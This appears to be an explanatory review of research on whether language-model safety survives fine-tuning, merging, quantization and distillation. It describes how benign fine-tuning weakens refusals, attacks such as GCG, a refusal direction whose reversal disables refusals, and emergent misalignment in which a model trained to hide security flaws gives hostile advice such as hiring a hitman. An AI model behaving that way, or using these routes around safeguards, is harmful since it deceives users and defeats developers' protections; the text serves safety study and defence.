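# Do safety properties of language models survive fine-tuning, merging, quantization and distillation?

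## What a safety property is, and four ways a model is changed

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it uses to turn input into output. Training is a search for good values of these weights. During pretraining, a developer adjusts them a little at a time so that the model predicts an enormous body of text more accurately. The largest models have a trillion or more weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

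A model fresh from pretraining will continue almost any text, including a request for instructions to build a weapon. Developers therefore add safety training. They show the model requests paired with acceptable responses, or reward the responses that human or automatic raters prefer, until it declines requests of that sort. This stage uses far less data than pretraining and alters the same weights, so the network has no separate compartment for safety that a later user could leave untouched. (Many services also filter what goes into and comes out of a model, but the filters sit outside the weights, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.)

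Developers test a model, and other people then change it. They train it further for their own task (fine-tuning), combine it with other models (merging), round its weights so that it fits on a cheaper computer (quantization), or use it to train a smaller model (distillation). A model produced in any of these ways is a derivative model, and its weights differ from the ones the developers tested. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists all four among the changes that can impair safety.

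### Four kinds of safety property

A safety property is a stated fact about a model's behaviour or knowledge that its developer relies on to limit harm. The most familiar one is refusal to help with harmful acts. Testers measure refusal by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting how many it turns down. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tests fine-tuned models on SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 requests in 44 categories, from hate speech and terrorism to unqualified medical advice.

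General dispositions, such as honesty, are harder to measure because they concern how a model behaves on tasks that mention no harm. To test honesty, the tester first asks a question neutrally to learn what the model treats as true, then asks it again in a setting where a false answer would serve a goal given in the prompt. Without the first step, the tester can't tell a lie from a mistake.

A developer may also rely on a model's lack of hazardous knowledge. This is usually measured with a test such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, where a score near one in four suggests that the model is guessing. Fraser and colleagues list WMDP among refusal benchmarks, but the difference between refusing and not knowing matters a good deal once someone changes the weights, because a model that refuses still holds the information and may give it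 out when the refusals weaken. Casper and colleagues write that, on the evidence so far, removing whole scientific domains from the pretraining data seems to build more durable safeguards than filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity. However, they also cite an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively once the prompt contained a relevant textbook or paper.

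Recognising harm is another separate ability. Testers measure it by asking the model to classify texts as harmful or harmless and comparing its answers with existing labels. Some models are built only for this task, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which reads a request and a response and labels the exchange safe or unsafe. XSTest is a rougher check for ordinary chat models. It contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, so a model that refuses everything handles every unsafe prompt correctly but fails on the safe ones. Conversely, a model can correctly classify a request as harmful and then carry it out.

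### Four changes to the weights

Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights $w$ on a new set of examples, each a prompt $x$ with a desired response $y$. The standard objective, as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write it, is to make the desired responses as probable as possible, token by token:

$$\max_{\Delta w}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log p_{w+\Delta w}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

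This expression has no term for safety. If the examples contain no harmful requests, the objective neither rewards nor penalises a change in how the model handles them. The same is true when fine-tuning uses rewards in place of written answers, unless the rewards cover harmful requests.

Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and most people use a shortcut. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

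$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix and $r = 16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Low rank restricts the form of the update, but the update can still change a model's behaviour as much as full fine-tuning does. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning.

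Merging needs no training at all. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the model they started from, $\tau_i = w_i - w_0$. To merge several models, one adds their task vectors back to the common starting point, each with a scaling factor:

$$w_{\text{merged}} = w_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

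With $n$ models and every $\lambda_i$ equal to $1/n$, this is the plain average of their weights. The common ancestor matters because two networks trained from different random starting weights can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them then mixes unrelated parts. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint keep their units aligned. The same arithmetic can also make a model safer. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency.

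Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest point on a coarse grid:

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

Quantization usually sets the step size $s$ separately for each small block of weights, and it moves values outside the grid's range to the nearest endpoint. Weights commonly start at sixteen bits each, while four bits allow only sixteen grid points. Within the grid's range, no weight moves by more than $s/2$. The other three formulas give no such bound, but this one does not limit how much the model's text can change.

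Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In its classic form the student's weights $v$ minimise the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities over a set of prompts:

$$L(v) = \sum_{x}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_v(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Often only the teacher's written answers are available, not its probabilities, and distillation then means fine-tuning the student on those answers. The loss has no term for prompts outside the training set, so the student's behaviour on them depends on how the training generalises.

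### The question stated formally

Let $P$ be a safety property that holds of weights $w$, and let $T$ be an operation that turns $w$ into $T(w)$. For which $P$, and for which class $\mathcal{T}$ of operations, is it true that

$$P(T(w)) \ \text{ for every } T \in \mathcal{T}\,?$$

The description of $T$ has to include everything that affects the outcome, including the training examples and random seed for fine-tuning, and the other models and the factors $\lambda_i$ for merging. Distillation starts from two models, so $w$ can be either the teacher's weights or the student's starting weights. In the first case, the question is whether the teacher's safety carries over to the student. In the second, it is whether the student keeps the safety it had before distillation.

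Testing a model under operations $T_1, \dots, T_n$ shows at most that $P$ held under each of them, which is much weaker than the universal claim above. Establishing the universal claim requires either testing every operation in the class or supplying a proof, and a single failure refutes it. The difference matters in practice because safeguards that withstand some kinds of tampering fail against others, as Casper and colleagues point out.

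Whether a property survives depends on which changes are in the class $\mathcal{T}$. If $\mathcal{T}$ contains every change to the weights, no useful property survives, because one member of the class overwrites $w$ with the weights of an unsafe model of the same shape. Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion from practice, writing that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A guarantee must therefore state which changes it covers, much as an assume-guarantee contract in software engineering applies to a component only while its surroundings behave as agreed. At the other extreme, $\mathcal{T}$ may have one member. A developer who publishes a single four-bit version of a model can test that file directly instead of inferring its properties from the original.

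Even then, $P$ usually covers more than the test does. "Declines requests for help with nerve agents" applies to every phrasing of such a request in every language, but the test includes only a few of them.

### How refusal and attack success are measured

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it answers, and many papers use that name even when the requests are plain and nobody has disguised them. For prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$,

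$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(r_i, x_i)$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 if the response counts as a success for the person asking and 0 if not. The two rates add up to one only if every response is either a refusal or real help. Plenty are neither.

Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so the judge is nearly always a program. The crudest programs search for stock phrases of apology and count any response without one as a successful attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used both keyword matching and a language model to score attacks written in languages with little training data. The mean success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with the model judge. A likely reason is that a garbled or foreign-language reply contains no English apology. In such cases, a success rate from keyword matching alone is almost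 impossible to interpret.

Model judges do better, but they err too, and the errors do not cancel. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the rest, then the expected reading is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

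In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The rates differ because the judge detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses on the first system, while on the second it detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of safe responses.

Real error rates can be even larger. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passes 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flags 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, the formula gives a measured rate of about 40% for a model with a true rate of 5%, and about 49% for one with a true rate of 25%, so a 20-point rise appears as 9 points. The paper recommends using the benchmark's scores for relative grading and not as precise rates, which seems right if the judge errs equally often on both models.

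That proviso may not hold for derivative models, because changing a model can change how it writes. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, on multiple-choice science questions, and Llama Guard's harmfulness score for the most accurate version rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. This kind of training had taught the model to reply with a single letter, even to safety prompts. In one checkpoint they inspected, Llama Guard had marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The model's lost ability to hold a conversation therefore showed up in the score as a loss of safety.

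Some judges are more reliable. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human raters on 300 responses from distilled models. GPT-4o counted 150 as unsafe, and the human raters counted 136. Similar totals can hide disagreement over individual responses, but the gap of under five percentage points is small compared with the effects that some later experiments report.

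Safety results also depend on the test set. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics and, using the same judge throughout, found it safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on requests from BeaverTails. Some prompts labelled harmful are also not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities.

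The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the number of tries. A prompt that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average has a $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. One of the papers that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed compared a best-of-392 score with a rival method's single-try score. Results also vary by chance between training runs. When Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning recipe with five random seeds, the share of harmful requests that the resulting models fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers, each with one training run, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Better evidence comes from a single study that compares the original model with its derivative, using the same prompts, judge and sampling, and preferably includes some of the responses.

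### Fewer refusals and more harm

Even if a sound measurement shows that refusals have fallen, how much more harm the model can do depends on what it now says. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same responses for compliance and for harmfulness, and found that compliance was generally higher because the models often gave a safe answer without refusing. For their smallest model, with one billion weights, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training, so a developer who tracked only refusals would have concluded that safety was getting worse even as the harmfulness scores improved.

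An answer may also be useless to the person who wanted it. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* separately tests whether models have dangerous knowledge, can help plan harmful tasks and can judge harm. It reports a mismatch between how often attacks succeed and how much harmful knowledge the models have. It also finds that automatic judges tend to respond to toxic-sounding language, so a confident but wrong recipe can be scored as a success. These findings are a reason for caution about attack success rates, particularly for small models. They are less reassuring for a model that has the knowledge, because refusal may be the main thing preventing it from giving a correct answer.

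Harm can increase in ways that a refusal count doesn't measure. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of the text their models produced when they fulfilled hate-speech requests. A fine-tuned Llama model fulfilled more of these requests, but the average toxicity changed little, and some of the answers were essentially harmless. In a Mistral model fine-tuned on the same data, average and worst-case toxicity both rose.

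## Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals

Benign fine-tuning is further training on data with no harmful content, by someone who does not intend to weaken the model's safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that it can still weaken refusals. They also published HEx-PHI, a list of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that several later studies use as a test. Those studies also find weakened refusals in other models, but differ on the size and cause of the effect.

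### What a hundred ordinary examples can do

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave copies of two small open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. This brought attack success on HEx-PHI down to 0%. They then fine-tuned every weight on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They made five passes through the examples in batches of 20, for a total of only 25 updates.

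After fine-tuning, the Llama model whose safety training used 256 examples answered 85.7% of the harmful requests, and the one whose training used 10,000 answered 59.6%. The two Qwen models answered 72.4% and 67.5%. Dolly, another instruction dataset, had a similar effect. Alpaca also had a similar effect on a Llama model whose safety training used preferences between pairs of responses, raising attack success from 0% to 67.0%.

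Fine-tuning also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The standard Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, which is close to guessing. Its attack success of 71.2% after 5,000 examples is poor evidence about safety because training had damaged the model so broadly. But refusals can also weaken a great deal while most of a model's knowledge stays intact. After 100 examples, Qwen's attack success had risen from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU score had dropped by less than five points. Llama trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples is an even clearer example, with attack success up from 6.2% to 44.8% and a loss of about three points on MMLU.

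### Gradient conflict

A common explanation is that the new task pulls the weights in a direction that harms refusal. Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the model's loss on refusing harmful requests, with gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$, and let $g_{\text{user}}$ be the gradient on the user's data. A small training step changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{user}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation,

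$$L_{\text{safe}}(w - \eta\, g_{\text{user}}) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(w) - \eta\, g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

When the dot product is negative, which is called gradient conflict, the step that improves the user's task makes refusals less likely. Training only on examples that don't conflict may not be enough to protect refusals, because gradient conflict is not the only way fine-tuning weakens them.

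Guo and colleagues tried this. They ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely each one's gradient resembled the gradient from openly harmful training data:

$$c(x) = \frac{g_x \cdot g_{\text{harm}}}{\|g_x\|\,\|g_{\text{harm}}\|}$$

Training on an example with a high conflict score pushes the weights in the direction harmful training would. After fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring examples, attacks on the Llama models still succeeded 52.7% to 54.6% of the time, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for 100 random examples. When a ranking method from earlier work chose the low-conflict examples, the rate was 61.8% to 70.6%, and in one of three comparisons those examples did more damage than random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict worsens the loss of refusals but isn't necessary for it.

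That conclusion holds for conflict measured before training begins. The gradients change with every update, and an example that looks neutral at the start may conflict later. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested a method called A-GEM that checks for conflict at each step. It keeps a small store of safety examples, and whenever the dot product is negative it subtracts the conflicting part:

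$$g_{\text{user}} \leftarrow g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on school mathematics had an attack success rate of 66.0% after ordinary training and 0.9% after training with A-GEM. This result is hard to compare directly with that of Guo and colleagues, who used different models and data. Still, conflict that develops during training may matter much more than conflict visible at the start.

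There is also a reason to expect damage without any conflict. In a model that already refuses reliably, $g_{\text{safe}}$ is close to zero, so the first-order term says little. If $L_{\text{safe}}$ now measures how far the model has moved from its original refusals, the leading term for a weight change $\Delta$ is

$$L_{\text{safe}}(w + \Delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F \Delta$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how sensitive refusals are to weight changes in each direction. Moving the weights either way along a sensitive direction damages refusals. Guo and colleagues estimated $F$ separately for each block of weights and found that safety depends heavily on a few directions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, peak sensitivity in the last layer's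 output weights had grown 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

They think the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route from recognition to refusal near the output. When they decoded the intermediate layers into words, the signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer in the fine-tuned model, but the signal for compliant words overtook it. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusal words, but this is weaker evidence of damage near the output than it seems. The final layer's activations almost fully determine the next token, so copying them would restore the preference wherever in the network the damage began.

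*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with a version that other developers had fine-tuned on medical data. In the fine-tuned version, one middle layer wrote a refusal signal that was about a quarter weaker. The loss came almost entirely from weaker input from earlier layers, rather than from changes to that layer's own weights.

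### Four other explanations

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. If a model opens with an apology, it goes on to refuse, but a small change to the opening is enough to make it comply. Guo and colleagues tested a similar idea by forcing their fine-tuned Llama models to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Attack success dropped from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 safety examples, so the opening accounts for nearly all of that model's loss of safety. In the model with 256 examples, attack success dropped from 85.7% to 34.9%. The opening alone can't explain this model's loss of safety, because it often apologised and then helped anyway.

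Refusal may instead depend on a small set of weights that fine-tuning happens to overwrite. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that pruning and low-rank edits can break a model's refusals. If a few weights matter most, holding them in place should help. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods that Alssum and colleagues tested, does this with a penalty on moving each weight $w_i$ away from its value in the safe model:

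$$L(w) = L_{\text{user}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how much weight $i$ matters for safety. The penalty cut attack success from 46.4% to 8.7% after training on code, but only from 66.0% to 44.8% after training on mathematics. It also reduced the model's score on a coding test from 20.7% to 8.5%. The method scores each weight separately, so it would miss any refusal behaviour that depends on many weights changing together.

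A third idea is that models revert towards their pretraining behaviour, because pretraining uses far more data than safety training. This fits well with a result on StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, where extra safety training had raised the share of safe responses from 44.8% to 90.5%. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples brought it back to 47.0%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. They built one task vector from harmful training and another from further safety training, then measured how far the model moved along each. It drifted steadily in the harmful direction and hardly moved along the safety direction, while its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. This suggests that fine-tuning does not simply reverse safety training, which should have moved the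 model backwards along the safety direction. However, that direction came from extra training on a finished model and may not match the safety training that Qwen3-8B received before release. Most of the safety loss came late, after most of the drift, so a model may seem fine for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. If so, other recently learned skills should fade too. Guo and colleagues trained their models on science questions and then on the 100 Alpaca examples, after which accuracy on the questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. These drops are much smaller than the loss of refusals, but the comparison is uneven because Llama was using an old skill. It already answered 92.6% of the questions correctly before training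 on them. A fairer control would be a harmless habit the model learned as recently as its refusals.

The fine-tuned model quickly relearns to refuse. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This supports the view that the model still recognizes harm but loses the link from recognition to refusal, though it doesn't establish which of the changes described above breaks that link.

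### Why the size of the loss varies

Other studies report much smaller effects. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, fine-tuned models from five families on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, with 9,000 examples per task. Average attack success rose only from 32.21% to 39.91%, and one model, GLM-4-9B, barely changed. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on many datasets with one LoRA recipe and found both small and large losses.

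Each of the following comparisons stays within a single study:

| Study | What differed | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | Mathematics or film-review sentiment | 66.0% or 6.2% |
| Aliev and colleagues | General instructions (OpenHermes) or mathematics | 41.0% or 8.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | 256 or 10,000 earlier safety examples | 85.7% or 59.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Every weight or LoRA, 100 examples | 59.6% or 11.0% |
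| Aliev and colleagues | Every weight or LoRA, average of four tasks | 14.6% or 21.8% |

The training data matters. General instruction sets seem especially damaging to safety, perhaps because they teach a model to answer whatever it is asked. But fine-tuning on mathematics greatly reduced safety in one study and reduced it little in another, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it made Llama-3.1-8B safer on one test set. The starting model may explain part of the difference between studies. Alssum and colleagues began with a pretrained model and added 10,000 safety examples of their own, while Aliev and colleagues used the chat model that Meta had already trained for safety.

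Studies disagree on whether LoRA weakens refusals less than full fine-tuning. In Guo and colleagues' study, a model kept its refusals after LoRA training on 100 examples, possibly because it learned little. The run made only about 20 updates and hardly changed the MMLU score. With 5,000 examples, the same model's attack success rate reached 31.2%, still well below the 67.6% from training every weight. Aliev and colleagues found that LoRA weakened refusals more than full training did, but this result is less certain because their paper reports two different LoRA figures for each of the four tasks. The figures differ most for ARC, a set of science questions, at 8.6% and 41.7%.

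The effect of learning rate is harder to assess because none of the comparisons in the table changes it alone. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute much of the loss of safety to aggressive training settings. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned at 2.5 times the learning rate of their own safety training, and the drop in MMLU scores suggests that this rate was aggressive.

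Some of the variation comes from differences between judges. The SafeGene models started at attack success rates between about 20% and 46%, which is high for chat models facing plain requests. Wang, Kou and colleagues had a second judge score a sample of responses from Qwen2.5-7B. It counted 56 successes in 2,400 responses (2.3%) before fine-tuning and 80 in 2,400 (3.3%) after, while the first judge's averages for that model were about 32% and 43%. Attack success rose after fine-tuning under both judges, but the first judge's rates were more than ten times higher.

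### What published derivatives look like

Models fine-tuned for experiments may not resemble the ones people download. Chhabra and colleagues tested five public models that other developers had adapted for medicine, law or finance. Four each answered at most 1% of plain harmful requests, and the fifth, a finance version of Google's Gemma 2, answered 21%. But GCG, an attack that uses a model's weights to search for text that defeats its refusals, succeeded on 31% to 66% of requests across the five models.

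Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, counted about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and filtered them by keyword and documentation. They then tested 14 models, including the originals, from two of the four families on 15 public benchmarks. Derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.9 points lower than the official chat model on a 100-point safety scale. Derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss.

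Even the Llama figure overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. The average includes the pretrained model, which never received the chat model's safety training, and leaving it out reduces the loss to about 3.1 points. The remaining models include one whose makers deliberately removed its refusals. Individual results ranged from 14 points less safe to 6 points safer. The Qwen derivatives had a different problem, scoring an average of 20 points worse on accepting harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

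Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, so their averages don't estimate the rate for the whole site. Their three judges also all agreed on only 22.4% of items. The census is better evidence of wide variation among derivatives than of any particular average. A family's average is a poor substitute for testing the specific model someone plans to download.

### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

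A developer who controls the training can rehearse refusals while the model learns its new task. Alssum and colleagues got their most consistent results with Dark Experience Replay. Before fine-tuning, the method stores some harmful prompts $x$ together with the safe model's raw output scores $z$. Training then adds a penalty for departing from those scores:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{user}}(w) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\,\|f_w(x) - z\|^2$$

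Here $f_w(x)$ is the current model's scores. After training on mathematics, attack success was 0.5% instead of 66.0%, and the share of test problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. Results for code and sentiment were similar. The store held only 250 safety examples for a dataset of 5,000.

The main drawback is over-refusal: the replay models refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary training. Those models were trained on data that was one-tenth harmful, so the rates after purely benign fine-tuning could differ. Another method, Learning without Forgetting, keeps the model's internal activations on the user's data close to those of the safe model and needs no stored safety examples. It kept attack success between 2.1% and 4.3% and refused at most 3.0% of the harmless prompts, but it failed when a fifth of the training data was harmful.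 The study's safety tests used plain requests, and its largest models had seven billion weights.

### Repairing a model afterwards

Many people receive a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. For them, the simplest repair is the short retraining that Guo and colleagues used. It usually reduced performance only slightly, but one Llama model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Guo and colleagues did not report whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests.

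SafeGene avoids retraining the whole model each time. Its makers deliberately weaken a copy of a safe model, then train a LoRA adapter that makes the copy behave like the original again. They keep the adapter's updates only in the layers that respond most to harmful text, and add these to any fine-tuned model with the same architecture:

$$W'_\ell = W_\ell + \alpha_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell^{\text{safe}}$$

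Building the adapter took 3,000 safety examples, but each new model needs only a few to set one number $\alpha_\ell$ per layer. Average attack success fell from 39.91% to 28.44%, below the level before fine-tuning, and task accuracy stayed at about 90%. The tests used single text requests and did not cover longer conversations, other languages or tool use. Accuracy on classification tasks also wouldn't show whether a model had started refusing harmless questions.

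Two other repairs need no training at all. They rely on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) that one direction in a model's internal activations largely controls refusal. To find it, one takes the average activation on harmful prompts and subtracts the average on harmless ones. With $r$ as this direction, scaled to length one, the basic patch strengthens whatever a layer already writes along it:

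$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

Han and Takahashi extract directions once from the official chat model and reuse them to patch its derivatives. For small models, this takes a minute or two on one graphics processor. The main version of the patch raised the average safety score of the Llama derivatives from 50.9 to 59.3, above the official model's 55.8, and reduced acceptance of harmless requests by 2.1 points. However, three of the eight Llama models got worse overall. A more forceful version improved the Qwen derivatives' resistance to cyber-misuse by 26.8 points but reduced their acceptance of harmless requests by 21.8. Han and Takahashi did not test attacks designed to defeat the patch, and they warn that reversing the direction's sign would weaken refusals.

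Chhabra and colleagues try to limit the side effects by applying the patch only to the part of a layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. The patch reduced the share of plain harmful requests that their finance version of Gemma 2 answered from 21% to zero, and the share of harmful finance requests it answered from 71.8% to 7.0%. The finance version of Llama 2 improved much less, and GCG attacks still succeeded on 47% of requests after the patch. False refusals rose by only 0.2 points on average, but that test used ordinary Alpaca instructions, which few models would mistake for harmful ones. Han and Takahashi used a harder test. The method also needed separate tuning for each model.

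HyperSafe adds a small classifier to a fine-tuned model without changing the model's weights. The classifier is 3–4% of the model's size and uses the model's activations to detect harmful prompts and trigger refusals. A second network, trained on 18 other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, generates the classifier from the model's activations on 50 sample prompts. The harmful response rate fell below 1% on every model held out from that training, and average task accuracy dropped by less than one point. As with any filter outside the weights, removing the classifier removes the protection.

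## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

A model can keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning and still become dangerous in other ways. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it gave hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict it.

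### The experiment and its controls

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. One answer, for example, copied a file and then let every user of the computer modify it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

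The fine-tuned model then answered eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines that might cause wooziness, and suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a later model, reached about 50%.

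The 20% figure is probably too high for questions in general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked the eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Three control datasets help to isolate the cause. None of them produced similar misalignment in the original tests:

| Training data | Shared with the insecure-code set | What the result counts against |
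|---|---|---|
| Secure code | The requests | Fine-tuning on code is enough |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Harmful content | Losing refusals is enough |
| Insecure code that the user asks for, such as for a class | The answers | Learning to write insecure code is enough |

The second control separates this effect from the loss of refusals. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly hostile, while the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests. The third control uses the same insecure code but has the user ask for it for a lesson, so the assistant doesn't seem malicious, as it does when it hides a flaw in someone's program. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the training data drives the effect.

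Later work weakens the third control. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and found almost no misalignment on the plain questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same note. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and found misalignment rates of 4.5% to 8.0% after educational training and 1.8% to 5.2% after ordinary insecure-code training. A stated legitimate purpose can reduce the effect but doesn't reliably prevent it. The secure-code control has held up better, with near-zero misalignment in GPT-4.1 with or without the note.

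The effect also doesn't depend on the loss of earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues produced it in a pretrained model that had never received safety training, although they had to put the questions in a coding template to get usable answers.

### The persona explanation

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives the main mechanistic account. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona because that persona makes the bad answers more probable, which lowers the training loss. The persona then affects answers on every subject.

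To test this, the team at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, each active on relatively few inputs. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000, adding a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the activations $h$ in one layer:

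$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The feature with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on instructions for a chatbot to play a rule-breaking character. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

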